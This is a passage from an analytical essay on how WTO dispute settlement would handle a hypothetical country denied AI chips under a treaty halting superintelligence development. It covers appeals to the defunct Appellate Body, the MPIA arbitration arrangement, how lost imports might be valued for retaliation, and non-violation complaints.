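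An exporter can stop this process by appealing. The Appellate Body needs three of its seven members to hear a case, but the United States has blocked all appointments for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members. A party may still file an appeal, and WTO members may not adopt a panel report until the appeal is over. Since nobody can hear the appeal, the report stays unadopted, the compliance period never begins, and the complainant cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

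The United States did this with all five of the security rulings it lost in December 2022, appealing the four on steel and the one on Hong Kong labels (The Vibes, *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs*, 2023). In the notice for Norway's steel case, the American ambassador, Pagán (2023), repeated the American position on security questions, but offered to talk and suggested mediation or a non-violation complaint. USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2023) added that nobody should take the appeals as a request to re-evaluate American security decisions. The United States appealed to prevent the rulings from taking effect, not to get different ones.

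None of the nine governments that challenged the steel tariffs obtained a decision that the United States had to carry out. METI's study describes how each case went. Canada and Mexico settled in May 2019, and India settled in 2023 as part of a package of disputes. The European Union moved its case to an arbitration that both sides immediately suspended without a date for resuming. Russia's panel had not reported when the study appeared. The other four governments won the rulings that are now stalled on appeal.

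The United States continues to block appointments to the WTO Appellate Body. It did so for the hundredth time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. By 24 November the count had reached 102, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Colombia made the proposal to fill the vacancies on behalf of 132 members. The United States replied that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of operation for years.

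At the same November meeting, Brazil requested a panel on US duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on Brazilian goods. The United States blocked the request, which a respondent can do once. Brazil is pursuing the case even though it must know that the United States could prevent the adoption of any ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

Members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final. That would give Country Z a binding ruling even against the United States, so Washington will probably insist on an exemption for security. In *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, Maruyama and Wolff (2023), two former general counsels of USTR, doubt that the United States will accept binding rulings again unless members agree that panels cannot review security claims.

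### Suing Washington, The Hague, Tokyo, Seoul or Taipei

Since 2020, some members have used the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a substitute for the Appellate Body. They agree in advance to send appeals in disputes between them to arbitrators, who are drawn at random from a pool of ten. The awards are binding without a vote of the membership, and the winner can proceed to authorised retaliation as in other WTO disputes. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023), written after the first award, describes the procedure. That award concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and even the United States praised the arbitrators' reading of the anti-dumping rules.

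Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists the European Union, Japan and China among the participants in March 2026, but not the United States, South Korea or Taiwan. Cambodia joined in September, bringing the total to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The arrangement helps only if both sides belong to it. As *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains, a dispute between a participant and an outsider can still be left unresolved by an appeal to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases.

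The outcome of Country Z's case would therefore depend on whom it sued and on whether it had joined the MPIA itself.

| Defendant | Main contribution to AI chips | If Country Z is in the MPIA | If Country Z is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design and export licences | Ruling can go into the void | Ruling can go into the void |
| Netherlands, with the EU | Lithography machines | Binding result | Ruling can go into the void |
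| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Binding result | Ruling can go into the void |
| South Korea | Memory | Ruling can go into the void | Ruling can go into the void |
| Taiwan | Fabrication | Ruling can go into the void | Ruling can go into the void |

An exporter that can appeal into the void might choose not to. The European Union and Türkiye agreed on a one-off arbitration in a 2022 dispute over medicines, although Türkiye is not in the MPIA. But the EU appealed into the void against Russia in 2020, and South Korea did so against Japan in 2021. Taiwan would have more to lose from weakening the WTO than most exporters, because the WTO is one of the few major international organisations in which Taiwan is a full member. Taiwan also depends on American protection, so it could hardly supply Country Z if the United States objected.

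Country Z wants finished chips, but the table shows that the defendants it could get a binding ruling against sell mostly equipment and materials. It has no chip factory and has never tried to buy a lithography machine, so a Dutch refusal does it no harm and would justify little or no retaliation. It could still challenge the Dutch rule for its wording alone, and a binding ruling against one party's membership condition would embarrass every other party that applied the same article of the treaty.

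China might be the most useful defendant, because it makes AI chips, would help to lead the halt and belongs to the MPIA. If China refused to sell chips to Country Z under a membership condition, and Country Z also belonged to the MPIA, China could not escape the ruling by appealing. The coalition's two leaders would then be applying the same rule from very different legal positions.

### What the refused order is worth

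If Country Z reached the stage of retaliation, its barriers would have to be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", meaning the harm the breach causes. In most disputes, that harm is lost exports. In 1999, for example, arbitrators estimated how much more beef the United States would have exported to Europe if the European Communities had lifted their ban on hormone-treated meat, and allowed it to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year.

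Country Z has lost imports instead. The refused order was worth about $312 million, but Country Z's company still has that money. Its loss is what the chips would have been worth to it beyond their price, or the extra cost of a substitute. Because the remedy applies only to the future, the arbitrators would also have to estimate what Country Z would buy each year after the deadline, rather than price the original order. If the company replaced its 10,000 chips every four years, it would spend about $78 million a year.

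| Way of measuring the harm | Assumption | Annual retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lost trade | Arbitrators treat lost imports like lost exports | $78 million |
| Extra cost of a substitute | Renting equivalent chips costs 20 per cent more | $16 million |
| Lost benefit to the buyer | The chips are worth 25 per cent more to the company than their price | $20 million |
| Foreign sales lost by the translation firm | Arbitrators count indirect losses | Unknown, and probably zero |

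Country Z would ask for the first method, which is the easiest to apply. The exporter would answer that the method counts money Country Z never lost. It could also cite the dispute over European banana imports, in which arbitrators refused to count the American fertiliser and machinery that Latin American growers would have bought. That precedent would make it hard for Country Z to recover the translation firm's lost sales.

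No arbitrator appears to have valued lost imports. The nearest precedents are complaints by buyers against export restrictions. Espa (2018) counts three disputes since 2009 over China's restrictions on raw materials. China removed the restrictions ruled unlawful in the first two, and the third never reached retaliation. In November 2022 a panel ruled for the European Union against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports, but Indonesia appealed the next month to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. Arbitrators have accepted a loss other than lost exports. In 2004 they let the European Communities count what their companies had to pay under an unlawful American anti-dumping law. That decision gives some support to the substitute-cost method.

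The requirement that retaliation be equivalent to the harm is contested even in ordinary cases. Spamann, in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, questions whether there is a sensible way to judge equivalence. Grossman and Sykes, in an article on a dispute over American cotton subsidies, ask what the standard can mean in economic terms. Both questions would be harder to answer if the complainant had lost imports.

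Whatever the figure, Country Z would have to find an effective way to retaliate. Tariffs on $78 million of American goods would have little effect on the United States, and Country Z's own consumers would pay most of them. It could ask instead to suspend other obligations. Ecuador won permission in the banana dispute to suspend European intellectual property rights, because tariffs on European goods would have hurt its own economy. Country Z might suspend intellectual property rights in American software, or restrict exports of a mineral that chipmakers need. Restricting a scarce mineral would give it real leverage, but most countries don't have one to restrict.

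### Complaints without a breach

A non-violation complaint, which American officials prefer in security cases, would let the exporter keep its measure. USTR's *Opening Statement of the United States of America* (2022) in the Hong Kong case argued that such a complaint could still lead to authorised countermeasures. The dispute rules partly support this, since an arbitrator can value the loss, but its suggestions for an adjustment don't bind either side.

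A non-violation complaint suits Country Z poorly. Most successful ones have concerned tariff cuts, where a government lowered a tariff and then did something unexpected that took away the sales its trading partner hoped to gain. Governments that abolished their chip tariffs in the 1990s helped sellers of chips rather than buyers like Country Z. Country Z would have to argue, with a detailed justification, that it legitimately expected to keep buying AI chips. An exporting country with chip controls dating from 2022 would reply that Country Z should have foreseen the refusal, although the test is usually what a government could have foreseen when it negotiated the benefit.

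Even a successful complaint might achieve nothing, because the exporter could also appeal that ruling to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear it. Maruyama and Wolff add that governments have rarely used this procedure and that the United States has never explained how it would work for security measures. They describe an earlier attempt to avoid the security question, in Nicaragua's challenge to the American embargo of 1985. The panel's mandate barred it from examining the American security claim. The panel concluded that it could not find the United States either in compliance with its obligations or in breach of them, and GATT's members never adopted its report.

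### Retaliating without permission

Country Z might raise its tariffs without waiting for a ruling, but the dispute rules forbid this. A member may not decide for itself that another has broken the agreement, and may not retaliate until the Dispute Settlement Body authorises it.

After the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2018, China tried to get around that rule by arguing that the tariffs were really safeguards. Safeguards are emergency protection for a domestic industry, and affected countries may respond with tariffs of their own if no compensation is agreed. A panel rejected the argument in August 2023, in dispute DS558. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* explains that the panel looked at the design and legal basis of the American tariffs and found that the United States had imposed them under the security exception. China's tariffs therefore broke Articles I and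 II of the GATT. The panel did not examine whether the American tariffs met the conditions of the security exception, but another panel had already found that they did not.

The United States invoked the security exception unlawfully, but doing so still deprived China of the right to respond immediately. An exporter that refused chips on security grounds could argue that Country Z had no such right either. Losing the right made little practical difference to China, which CSIS expected to appeal to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body and keep its tariffs. A small country that depends on its good standing at the WTO would take a greater risk by doing the same.

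Maruyama and Wolff propose making this kind of response lawful. Nobody would adjudicate whether the security exception justified a measure, but any member the measure harmed could retaliate immediately. They argue that large countries already retaliate without permission, and that an automatic right to retaliate would discourage doubtful security claims.

Under this proposal, Country Z could retaliate on the day of the refusal instead of waiting several years. Valuing the lost imports would still be a problem, and the proposal favours countries with large markets, since an exporter would notice tariffs imposed by India but not those imposed by a country of five million people. The proposal might suit a halt coalition well. A government that believes superintelligence threatens all life should be willing to accept some tariffs to prevent it, and it would no longer need to persuade a panel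 that there was an emergency.

### Complainants once the great powers are inside

China has brought the only WTO complaint so far against American AI chip controls. If it helped lead a halt, it would have little reason to pursue that case and might face similar ones itself. If other large buyers such as India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Malaysia or Singapore stayed outside the treaty, they would be the new complainants. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on the March 2026 list of MPIA participants, so any exporter that lost to them could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Brazil, Malaysia and Singapore are on the list and could obtain binding rulings against China, Japan or the European Union, which also participate.

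If the European Union stayed outside the treaty, it would be the most formidable complainant. Since 2021, EU law has allowed it to retaliate when a government loses a WTO case to it, appeals to the defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. It is doubtful that the WTO's ban on unilateral retaliation permits this, but the EU's market is large enough for the threat to matter.

Smaller countries could share the work of a challenge. When several members complain about the same measure, the WTO should where possible give them a single panel, and each winner can seek its own retaliation. If ten countries each lost what Country Z did, their losses would total about $780 million a year on the most generous estimate. A developing country can also insist on a panellist from a developing country and get free legal advice from the WTO secretariat.

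### How much a ruling would still matter

Maruyama and Wolff think that security claims will in practice remain beyond the reach of judges, because governments that feel strongly enough will ignore the rulings. CSIS goes further and concludes that members can keep breaking the rules without consequence. The American record supports them, since the United States withdrew none of its measures in response to the December 2022 rulings. An American president who had signed a halt treaty would be even less likely to withdraw restrictions on chip trade, which would matter far more than the origin-labeling rule at issue in one of those cases.

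The settlements over steel are only weak evidence against this view. Canada, Mexico and India were also negotiating with Washington about other matters, and Canada and Mexico had already retaliated, so their WTO cases may have contributed little. Governments still seek rulings, which is a better sign that rulings keep some value. China won a panel report in July 2026 against Türkiye's measures on electric cars, and the two countries have repeatedly asked members to delay adopting it, most recently until 17 December, while they look for a solution. Türkiye is bargaining even though it could have blocked the report by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, and the unadopted report strengthens China's position in the talks.

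WTO law would still constrain some members of a large coalition. The European Union and Japan have agreed with dozens of other countries to accept binding appeals, and have spent years defending that system. If they lost to another participant, they would have to change their export rules or accept authorised retaliation, while the United States could keep the same condition without legal consequences. Dutch and Japanese ministers would then have a good reason to press for a safeguards condition. Washington and Beijing could overrule them, but a chip embargo depends on keeping Dutch machines and Japanese materials off the market, which gives the two governments some leverage.

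The terms of a settlement could spread in the same way. The dispute rules require any agreed solution to respect the rights of other members. If the Netherlands or China ended a case by supplying Country Z under inspection, every other country outside the treaty could demand the same terms under the most-favoured-nation rule. For all of them, one settlement might then replace the requirement to join the treaty with a requirement to accept safeguards.

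A ruling's effect on states still deciding whether to join is harder to predict. Some might join sooner if they saw that even a winning complainant got no chips. Others might hesitate to accept intrusive inspections from governments that had just ignored a tribunal, since parties to the draft agreement rely on the coalition to apply its rules fairly. A hesitant government would probably care less about the panel's reasoning than about whether the coalition had offered Country Z a reasonable way to get its chips before the case began.
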